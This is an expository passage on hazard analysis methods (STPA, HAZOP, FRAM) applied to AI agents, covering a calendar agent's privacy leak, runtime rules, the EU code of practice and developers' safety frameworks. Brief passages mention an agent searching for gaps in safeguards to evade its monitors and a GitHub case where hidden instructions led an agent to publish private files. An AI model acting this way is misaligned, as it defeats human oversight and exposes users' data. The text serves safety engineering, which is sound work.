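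The claim is plausible, but it concerns only the commands in the analysts' diagram. Suppose a household robot can give 12 commands that matter for safety and the diagram shows nine. Applying the four types to each of the nine gives 36 questions, so the analysts can fill every cell in the table without asking the 12 questions about the other three commands. A filled cell can also be incomplete, because analysts have to think of contexts, such as a wet floor, themselves.

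The handbook makes a bolder claim, that STPA always found what the older methods found. Heikkilä and colleagues were right that it gives no direct references for this, only a footnote to the website of MIT's STPA workshops. The handbook also reports that in some evaluations the system had already had an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about, and only STPA found the cause. This is a better test than pooling two teams' lists, because the accident is a real hazard that neither team chose. But the handbook doesn't give the number of such trials or the analysts' results on other hazards. Even if STPA always did better than the older methods, it could still miss hazards that they also miss.

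### Gaps in the description of the system

STPA analysts work from losses down to hazards, so they have no reason to look for hazards that lead only to harms they don't count as losses. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analysed a seemingly harmless product, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 groups with a stake in it, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails, and considered what each group valued. One hazard they found was the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. An analyst who counted only injuries to hikers as losses would have had no reason to look for it. Leveson and Thomas point out that a hazard may be missing from the list if an important unsafe control action leads to none of the listed hazards, but this helps only if somebody has already noticed the action.

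Analysts can also leave a controller out of the diagram. For the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in Germany, an obvious diagram would include the pilots, the air traffic controller on the ground and TCAS, the on-board system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Leveson and Thomas add the airline, because it trains pilots for cases where TCAS and the ground controller disagree. Maintenance staff also mattered, because work on the control centre's equipment had disabled the audible warning of a conflict between aircraft, and the controller did not know. Analysts who left maintenance out might still have considered a silent alarm, since STPA covers missing feedback, but they would probably have treated it as a fault rather than something colleagues might do on purpose without telling the controller.

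Such omissions are hard to spot in review. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that a control structure is supposed to leave out detail, which makes it very difficult to check that everything necessary is there. Thomas designed his formal procedure for writing loss scenarios partly so that reviewers could find gaps. They can use it to find a missing scenario for a command in the diagram, but not to find a controller that the diagram omits.

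Drawing the system's boundary too narrowly causes a similar problem. The anti-theft device that stranded rental cars on Washington's ferries looks safe if the system is a car on land. If the system includes the ferry, cars routinely move with their engines off. However, Carlucci and colleagues expected that widening the boundary to include harms to society would make their analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements.

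Sometimes the right component is in the diagram but nobody knows everything it can do. Leveson and Thomas describe a planned test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. A HAZOP team that applied "other than" to "fire the dummy missile" would have written down this deviation, but without knowing about the substitution, it might have found no cause and dismissed the idea. The testers in Anthropic's 2026 incidents were similarly unaware that their models could reach the internet.

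### Attackers and unsafe designs

HAZOP teams normally consider one deviation at a time, but an attacker can arrange two at once. Someone who wanted to burn down the kitchen could cover the robot's heat sensor and then ask it to fry something. The 420 deviations in the earlier HAZOP example form 87,990 pairs, far too many for a team to discuss.

STPA's questions about adversaries work less well if the adversary is the agent itself. Each loss scenario describes one route to harm, and an agent trying to evade its monitors could look for a route the analysts had not described. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem, except that the agent is searching for gaps in the safeguards.

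HAZOP can also miss hazards in the intended design, because its teams assume that design is safe. In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft made a soft landing in a crosswind in Moscow. Its weight did not trigger the switches on the wheels, so the software blocked reverse thrust. The pilots expected reverse thrust as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. If the stated intention is "no reverse thrust until the switches detect weight", the software did not deviate from it. A HAZOP team might still have found the hazard by examining the landing as a whole, but if they had examined only that rule, they would have found it working.

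### Drift, and what FRAM adds

A hazard analysis can be correct when the team finishes it and wrong two years later because people no longer work the way it assumes. Before the Überlingen collision, the control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had not done so at night. The designers of TCAS assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow its instructions when they conflicted with the ground controller's. The airline involved had not done so for a long time, and apparently nobody was making sure that it did.

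The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, is meant for this kind of gradual change. Analysts describe work as a set of functions, such as "review the code". Each function has up to six aspects:

- **Input:** what starts the function or what it transforms
- **Output:** its result
- **Precondition:** what must be true before it starts
- **Resource:** what it uses up
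- **Control:** what regulates it
- **Time:** its deadlines and other time limits

The output of one function may be the input, resource or control of another, so variation in one can spread to others. Analysts then consider what would happen if several functions were at the least strict end of their acceptable range at the same time, since this can cause a hazard without any part failing.

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM alongside STPA to study a company's internal coding agent. They modelled four everyday functions: a developer sets the agent tasks, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring system scores the agent's sessions afterwards. Two background functions supply computing infrastructure and set policies and permissions. They derived four patterns from the connections between these functions.

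| Pattern | How it develops |
|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows |
| Model swap | The company installs a new model, but its monitors are still tuned to the old one |
| Codebase saturation | The agent's own code and tests become the standard for judging its later work |
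| Anchored review | A reviewer reads the agent's explanation with the code and confirms what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently |

Correlated drift best shows why small changes matter. Suppose four independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes. Together they miss 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If each drifts until it misses 30%, together they miss 0.3⁴, or 81 in 10,000. Each safeguard still catches 70% of harmful changes, but 81 times as many get past all four. The real increase could be larger because the same policies shape all four everyday functions and the same pressures, such as productivity and alert fatigue, loosen them together, so the safeguards may all miss the same changes.

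FRAM added an account of how some of the hazards on the study's STPA list could develop over months of ordinary work, but it added no new hazards. The researchers linked every FRAM pattern to hazards already on that list, and the model swap closely resembles their hazard of safeguards that do not match the model. The patterns also suggest what to measure, such as the number and age of permission exceptions and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer.

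FRAM did not fit this setting perfectly. Its analysts are supposed to observe people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. They also had to set aside FRAM's assumption that technology varies little, because an agent's output varies a great deal. FRAM also assumes that people and machines work as well as they can under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to evade its monitors. Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

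STPA analysts can address drift without FRAM if somebody keeps checking their assumptions. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording each important assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. For example, an airline regulator could have checked pilots' training records long before the collision. Leveson and Thomas want organisations to plan their response in advance because people tend to explain away signs of growing risk.

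### Different analysts, different hazards

Carlucci and colleagues consider it normal for analysts to reach different results from the same sources, because such methods cannot remove human judgement and are meant to make it open to inspection.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, compared STPA with two other systems-based methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. They measured how consistent analysts' results were when they repeated an analysis, and how well those results matched a reference standard. STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between them. An analyst who repeats an STPA may therefore produce a noticeably different list of risks.

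STPA did better in a later comparison. McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, applied STPA, FRAM, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS to a hypothetical workplace and compared the results with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the best score on a measure that combines hits and errors. However, only one analyst used each method, so STPA may have done better because its analyst was the most skilled.

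A risk counted as a false alarm may be a real one missing from the benchmark. Experts reviewed the false alarms in Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* and concluded that they might be credible risks. The study tested only Net-HARMS. Individual participants performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' analyses.

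Pooling several analysts' findings catches more hazards. If each analyst independently finds a share p of the hazards, n analysts together find 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3, four analysts find about 76%. Real teams will gain less because people tend to overlook the same things. For example, if all four work from a diagram that omits a tool, none of them is likely to find that tool's hazards.

### Long lists without priorities

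Pooling also makes the list longer. For their trail chatbot, Hong and colleagues identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. That is still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. Hong and colleagues had 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each hazard and found the analysis could quickly become unmanageable.

Heikkilä and colleagues note that neither HAZOP nor STPA prioritises hazards. Hong and colleagues chose three hazards for further work: poor personalisation, the lack of a central place to monitor the system, and users' inability to withdraw consent to data collection. They were demonstrating a method, so they may not have chosen the most important ones. Their list also included the chatbot recommending trails in hazardous conditions, which could get someone killed, but they did not select it.

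A team can rank hazards by probability. The HAZOP standard suggests using fault trees to estimate how likely an event is. Leveson and Thomas prefer to consider the worst case, and they give an example of an estimate that went wrong. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Good estimates are even harder to make for an agent with little operating history. But if a team considers only the worst case, many hazards can lead to a death, and the team cannot work on all of them at once.

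### When the model or its tools change

A team has to revise its analysis when the system changes. If a developer gives an agent a tool with three commands, the team has 12 new questions to answer, one for each of the four types applied to each command. It also has to reconsider the old tools, because a new one can combine with them to cause harm, as the calendar agent's tools did.

The need to revise the analysis is easier to overlook when the developer replaces the language model, because the diagram may keep the same commands and feedback while the controller makes its decisions differently. Every loss scenario about those decisions then has to be reviewed. Hong and colleagues identified this danger in the trail chatbot, where staff might trust a new model's improvements without checking how it works with the trail database.

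Leveson and Thomas suggest naming "signposts" in advance, which are events that trigger a new check of particular assumptions. One of their aviation examples is an increase in traffic density. An agent's developer could treat every model upgrade and every new tool as a signpost, which would avoid repeating the whole analysis on a fixed schedule.

### Language models as analysts

Language models could make such repetition affordable. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to suggest stakeholders, losses, hazards and safeguards, while people selected and merged the results. Generating hazards for all 145 losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers say they would not have anticipated many of these hazards without a systematic analysis.

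The model also helped them find a weakness in one of their own safeguards. They had added a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot but had not ensured that anyone would check it regularly, or keep checking after too many false alerts. They responded by adding automatic alerts, a procedure for eliminating false ones and a monthly check-in with the person responsible. Other output was less useful, such as an unsafe control action saying that premature changes, like upgrading the model without thorough analysis, "can destabilize operations". The handbook's standards call for a more specific context and a link to a hazard. No outside expert scored the results, and Hong and colleagues warn that developers without safety training may rely on the model too much and do a superficial analysis.

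People have assessed such output in a few studies. Reviewers who knew STPA accepted most of the entries that GPT-4o drafted for Raeisdanaei and colleagues, although many of the scenarios concerned unrelated systems. Earlier models did worse. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that one previous evaluation found less than half of the output correct and another found about half correct. All these models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

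Raeisdanaei and colleagues also compared the model with experts' work. They gave it 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five systems in the STPA handbook and asked which belonged together. It found every link in the handbook and proposed some extra ones, several of which were right. For example, the handbook had not linked needlessly exposing a bystander to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". This suggests that a model can usefully check an expert's analysis, but judging listed pairs is much easier than thinking of a missing hazard.

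*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the paper that applied STPA to an STPA tool, describes problems that such tools have without safeguards. They cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist. They write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". They present one model's verdict confidently without a second opinion, and keep no record of which prompt and model produced an entry.

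The paper's tool divides the work between a language model and ordinary code. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. For every command in that structure, the code creates four slots, one for each type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Eight automatic checks then look for problems such as vague wording and unverified standards. If they find an error, the tool does not release a PDF or email the report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

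The four slots for each command prevent the model from skipping a type of unsafe control action, but they do not make the analysis complete. The researchers had five models analyze a car's emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. At four slots per command, that is about 11 commands for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models filled in their tables, so most of the difference must come from how much of the system each model included in its control structure. A larger number is not necessarily better, since a model can split one command into several.

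The researchers also wrote 20 requests designed to provoke errors, such as invented citations and missing types. Adding 21 principles specific to hazard analysis to the tool's prompt raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general principles about being helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. The specific principles helped the tool avoid known errors, but the test did not measure whether it found more hazards.

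When the tool analysed its own design, it identified an average of 143 unsafe control actions with no principles and 97 with the full set. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign of a more focused analysis, but the tool may equally have left out real hazards. They had no analysis by human experts to compare it with, and they consider that comparison the most important validation still missing.

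## Turning hazard analysis into rules for an agent

Developers have to turn the constraints from a hazard analysis into rules that software can apply while the agent runs, whether people or a language model carried out the analysis. Doshi and colleagues work through this step for their calendar agent.

This agent can list events, change them and send email, and it revealed its user's medical treatment while rescheduling a meeting. Her appointment ran from noon to 1 pm, when she already had a meeting with Bob. The agent asked whether to move the meeting to 3 pm, she agreed, and it then sent the revealing email. There was no attacker, and no tool malfunctioned. The user had approved the new time but not the wording of the email.

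### What each method finds in the calendar agent

The table compares a plausible forbidden list with four HAZOP guide words and the four types of unsafe control action. The guide words apply to the step "email the new time to every attendee". Doshi and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the wording of every entry is invented. The last column shows which hazards come from their paper.

| Method | Entry | What it catches | Hazard in the paper? |
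|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list | Do not delete events | Little, because the agent has no deletion tool but can overwrite an event's details | Yes |
| Forbidden list | Do not email anyone outside the company | Emails to strangers, but not the leak to colleagues | No |
| Forbidden list | Do not disclose medical information | The leak, if the agent recognises the appointment as medical | Yes |
| HAZOP: no | The agent sends no notice | Bob turns up at noon | Yes |
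| HAZOP: as well as | The notice also gives the reason for the change | The leak | Yes |
| HAZOP: part of | The notice leaves out the new time | Bob knows only that the meeting has moved | No |
| HAZOP: other than | The notice goes to a different Bob | The right Bob hears nothing, and a stranger learns about the meeting | No |
| STPA: not provided | The agent does not email an attendee after moving a meeting | Bob turns up at noon | Yes |
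| STPA: provided | The agent emails details of an event to someone who is not attending it | The leak | Yes |
| STPA: too early, too late or out of order | The agent announces the new time before changing the calendar, and the change then fails | The email and the calendar disagree | No |
| STPA: stopped too soon | The agent stops after notifying three of five attendees | Two people turn up at noon | No |

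A single email has no duration, so the last row treats the whole round of notices as one command.

Only one entry in the forbidden list covers the leak, and none covers the missing notice. HAZOP and STPA both find both hazards, which fits the finding by Heikkilä and colleagues that the two methods mostly produce similar scenarios. But the comparison is biased in their favor, because anyone who fills in such a table after reading about the leak will find it again. An analyst who had never heard of the case might have written only "the notice also includes an attachment" beside the guide word "as well as" and missed the leak.

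### From two losses to two specifications

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA instead of following all four of its steps. They first derive the losses from what each affected person values. They then ask which behaviour could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements. They do not draw a control structure or consider the four types of unsafe control action.

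To prevent the loss of the user's privacy, notices must contain only the event's essential details, which are its time, place, title and description. They must not include private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it. The other attendees lose out if they learn of a change late, so the agent must promptly notify all of them whenever it updates an event.

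A language model could follow these requirements most of the time, but ordinary software cannot check them, because somebody has to interpret "essential", "private" and "promptly". Doshi and colleagues therefore refine them into two specifications:

- **SPEC1:** The details of every event are private to people who are not attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private. Every email must leave out data that is private to its recipient.
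- **SPEC2:** Each update to an event must be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

SPEC1 is a rule of information flow control, a branch of computer security that tracks where data may go. Let R(d) be the set of people who may see a piece of data d. If d is a detail of an event, R(d) contains the people attending that event. If the agent derives d from d₁ and d₂, then R(d) ⊆ R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂), so only people who may see both sources may see the result. The agent may email person r only if r belongs to R(d) for every piece of data d in the email.

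In the example, the user and Bob are allowed to see the meeting's title, and the user and her clinic are allowed to see the appointment's title. The sentence "our meeting has moved because of my treatment" draws on both events. Only the user is allowed to see both titles, so the agent may not send the sentence to anyone else. The agent still may not send it if the reason is reworded as "because of a doctor's visit", since that phrase comes from the same private title.

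This removes the need for a screening model to judge whether a title is sensitive. Software enforcing SPEC1 checks who is attending the event, so it protects a title like "Dr Patel, 12:00" just as well as an explicit one. It also blocks some harmless disclosures. Without the user's permission, the agent cannot tell Bob that the meeting clashes with a team lunch he isn't attending, even if nobody would mind.

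The rule about derived information also creates a difficulty. The agent chose 3 pm because the appointment occupied noon, so the new time depends partly on private data. SPEC1, read strictly, forbids the agent to tell Bob the new time, but SPEC2 requires it to. Doshi and colleagues let users confirm privacy labels, so the user's agreement to move the meeting could also count as permission to share the new time with Bob. The problem remains, because whatever a tool returns goes into the model's context and can influence everything it writes afterwards. If every such influence counts as derivation, the agent can send almost nothing without asking, but if too few count, it can reveal private details in a paraphrase.

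The specifications also miss some hazards. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent might move a high-priority meeting by mistake, but an agent that did so would satisfy both specifications as long as it told everyone and revealed nothing private. Both specifications also allow the out-of-order email in the table, because SPEC2 requires a notice after each update but doesn't forbid one before it. A developer who had gone through the four types could add a third specification that the agent may announce a change only once the calendar shows it.

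### Four kinds of rule

Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of rule to enforce the specifications. Separate software would intercept each tool call and apply the rules, so safety would not depend on the agent complying.

| Kind of rule | What the software does | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires | After each update, the agent must email each attendee once |
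| Allowlist | Permits without asking | The first notice to each attendee after an update needs no approval |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

These rules govern the order of tool calls and the movement of data between them. The blocklist is therefore more precise than a list of forbidden actions. It blocks an email that contains the appointment but allows one that contains only the meeting.

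The mustlist covers harmful omissions, the (¬a, c) cases in the earlier notation, which a forbidden list cannot cover. Under the mustlist, an agent that has just updated a meeting (the context) must email each attendee (the action), so an agent that moves the meeting and then stops has broken a rule.

However, that duty begins only with the update. If the agent notices the clash and does nothing, SPEC2 is never triggered, and the user ends up with two engagements at noon. To cover this omission, the developer would need another entry, such as one requiring the agent to propose a solution whenever a calendar change creates a clash.

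Enforcing a duty is also harder than enforcing a ban. The software only has to refuse a call to enforce the blocklist. It can enforce the mustlist by refusing every other call until the notices have gone out, but this achieves nothing if the agent has stopped making calls. The software would then have to send a standard notice itself or alert the user, and Doshi and colleagues do not specify which.

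Writing down duties alongside bans helps expose conflicts between them. Doshi and colleagues consider a cautious policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. This would prevent the leak, but the agent normally has to list events to discover a clash, so the policy would also block the notice that the mustlist requires. A developer who had thought only about privacy might miss this conflict. Their more flexible options are to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, to allow messages that follow an approved template, or to ask for confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company.

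Confirmation could in principle replace the other three kinds, since the software could ask the user about everything. But people who receive too many requests get used to approving them. Doshi and colleagues want the software to ask only about decisions that the analysis shows could lead to a loss. This link to a loss also distinguishes their rules from the robot constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues generated from images. A developer can trace the rule about notices back to the attendees' need for timely news, and drop it if the agent starts managing a calendar that nobody else uses.

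### Labels on data and tools

The software can apply these rules only if it has descriptions of which data is private and what each tool does. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. The MCP specification makes such descriptions optional and advises developers not to trust them. Doshi and colleagues propose making three labels compulsory: what a tool can do, such as read or write; whether its data is confidential; and whether anyone has verified its output.

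A rule can then refer to labels instead of particular tools. For example, the software could block any flow of private data into a tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". The same rule would address an incident on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where hidden instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents.

Rules based on labels also adapt better when the agent gains a tool. If the developer adds a tool for sending chat messages and labels it correctly, the ban on leaking private data covers it at once. SPEC2 names the update tool, so it would not cover a new tool for cancelling meetings. The agent could cancel a meeting without telling anybody until someone extended the mustlist.

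The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. If a tool's supplier labels a public posting tool as read-only, the software will let private data through. Doshi and colleagues think companies can probably trust labels on tools they built themselves, but that an open market would require trusted vendors or some form of certification. A plain "public" or "private" label is also too coarse for SPEC1, because Bob may see the meeting's title but a stranger may not. Developers could add a label that records who may see each item, but somebody would have to keep it accurate.

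### Checking the rules in Alloy

Doshi and colleagues tested their approach on a formal model rather than a working agent. They wrote the model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches for cases that violate a stated property. The model represents the steps the agent takes, the tools it calls, and the messages that pass between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. One property, `private_leak`, is true if private data reaches a tool that should not receive it. The model also requires safeguards, such as the user's confirmation, at particular points.

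Without any rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that emailed private data to an outsider, but it found none with the rules in force. It also confirmed that useful sequences remained possible, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants without a leak. This matters because rules that blocked every action would also prevent every leak.

The analyser examines every sequence up to a certain size. With three tools, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 possible sequences of up to five calls, without counting differences in what each message might contain. The analyser can check all of these, which no person would do by hand, but it would miss a leak that required more steps than the limit allows.

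The result also holds only for the model, which assumes that the labels are correct and that the software intercepts every call. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built that software or measured how many risky interactions the rules cover and how often they would interrupt users. The analyser checks only the properties that somebody has written down. It can show that `private_leak` never happens within the bound, but the hazard analysis has to identify missing properties, such as one that covers moving the wrong meeting.

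The approach suits narrow agents. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a single task because they consider it difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. They accept less autonomy and usefulness in exchange for stronger guarantees, and suggest that agents should not be used in some high-stakes settings.

### A list and a process in the EU's code of practice

Regulators face a similar choice between naming the dangers AI developers must look for and requiring developers to search for dangers themselves. The European Union does both in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code, published on 10 July 2025. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,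 Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

That chapter concerns the most advanced models, whose risks could affect society on a large scale. The law calls these systemic risks. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. In the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, every signatory must treat four risks as already identified:

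- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

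Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to search for other risks. A company first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of serious incidents and near misses. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. An appendix suggests 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors as possible sources, including a model's access to tools and the level of human oversight. A company could use these much as a HAZOP team uses guide words, for example by asking how access to tools might endanger public health. The appendix describes its entries as non-exhaustive, so the company's search does not end with them.

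Later measures require the company to write scenarios for each risk, model how the harm could come about, and include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The risk modelling must be state-of-the-art, but the code does not prescribe a method such as STPA. If the company concludes that the risks are unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced them and repeated the assessment. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report that includes the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, which form a kind of forbidden list within the wider analysis.

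For each of the four named risks, the company must define measurable levels of risk based at least partly on the model's capabilities. For any other risks it finds, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

The search covers only systemic risks, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The calendar agent's leak would probably not meet the first condition, since a much weaker model could make the same mistake. The chapter also applies to models rather than the products built with them, although companies must consider the surrounding software as far as they can reasonably foresee it. A business that deploys a calendar agent would still need its own hazard analysis.

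CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could meaningfully improve safety if companies adopt it widely. The code also requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. This could help with the duties that Carlucci and colleagues found nobody was named to carry out.

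The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that companies' own criteria still partly determine what counts as safe. She argues that companies make choices, such as when to stop testing, that they do not have to disclose as decisions, and she proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. But signatories must justify to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, so her objection applies mainly to the judgements behind that justification.

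### Risk categories in developers' own frameworks

Leading developers also publish frameworks that name the dangers they watch for. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the versions in effect in November 2025. Some developers have revised their frameworks since then, so the table shows how they selected risks at that time, not their current commitments.

| Developer | Main risk categories | How it looks for unknown risks |
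|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations under evaluation | No specific step before release, but adversarial testing and rewards for reporting flaws |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement; further research on long-range autonomy and on nuclear and radiological risks | Adversarial testing and rewards for reporting flaws |
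| Google DeepMind | Misuse for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment, on an exploratory basis | A commitment to keep assessing whether other areas pose severe risks |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Workshops with experts, followed by new assessments if they identify new dangers |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | No specific process |

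Nearly every framework covers biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks in some form, but manipulation is less widely covered, and only Google DeepMind, of the five, made it a category of its own. Anthropic considered including highly persuasive models and consulted experts, but concluded that the capability was not yet understood well enough. The EU code now requires both Anthropic and OpenAI to treat manipulation as an identified risk. A company that analyses its own products can find reasons to leave a danger out, which is a good argument for keeping a fixed list alongside the analysis.

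Meta's method came closest to hazard analysis. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, mapped how they could come about and looked for scenarios sufficient to cause them, much as STPA works down from losses. But Meta considered only outcomes it judged catastrophic and irreparable, so its method would not have covered smaller harms.

Two reviews from 2026 found that developers still pay too little attention to the setting in which a model works. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and examine its tools, permissions and surroundings less systematically. For the calendar agent, a capability test would show that the model can write a clear email, which is harmless in itself. The hazard comes from giving the model a private calendar, an email tool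 and colleagues to notify.

Ziosi and colleagues also see difficulties with the alternatives. Like Carlucci and colleagues, they doubt that methods such as HAZOP fit general-purpose models well. Published taxonomies of AI risks can reduce blind spots but may also give a false impression of completeness. Databases of past incidents over-represent events that attracted publicity. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a company's risk record also document the assumptions behind the listed risks, how the company identified them and what has changed since. A reviewer could then see that nobody had considered, say, a model's access to email.

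Casper and Mindermann (2026), drawing on the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that structured risk analysis techniques common in nuclear safety and aircraft control are not yet widely used for AI. Audits of whole systems and of the organisations that run them are also uncommon. They also say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and call for stronger incentives and accountability so that companies use those methods.
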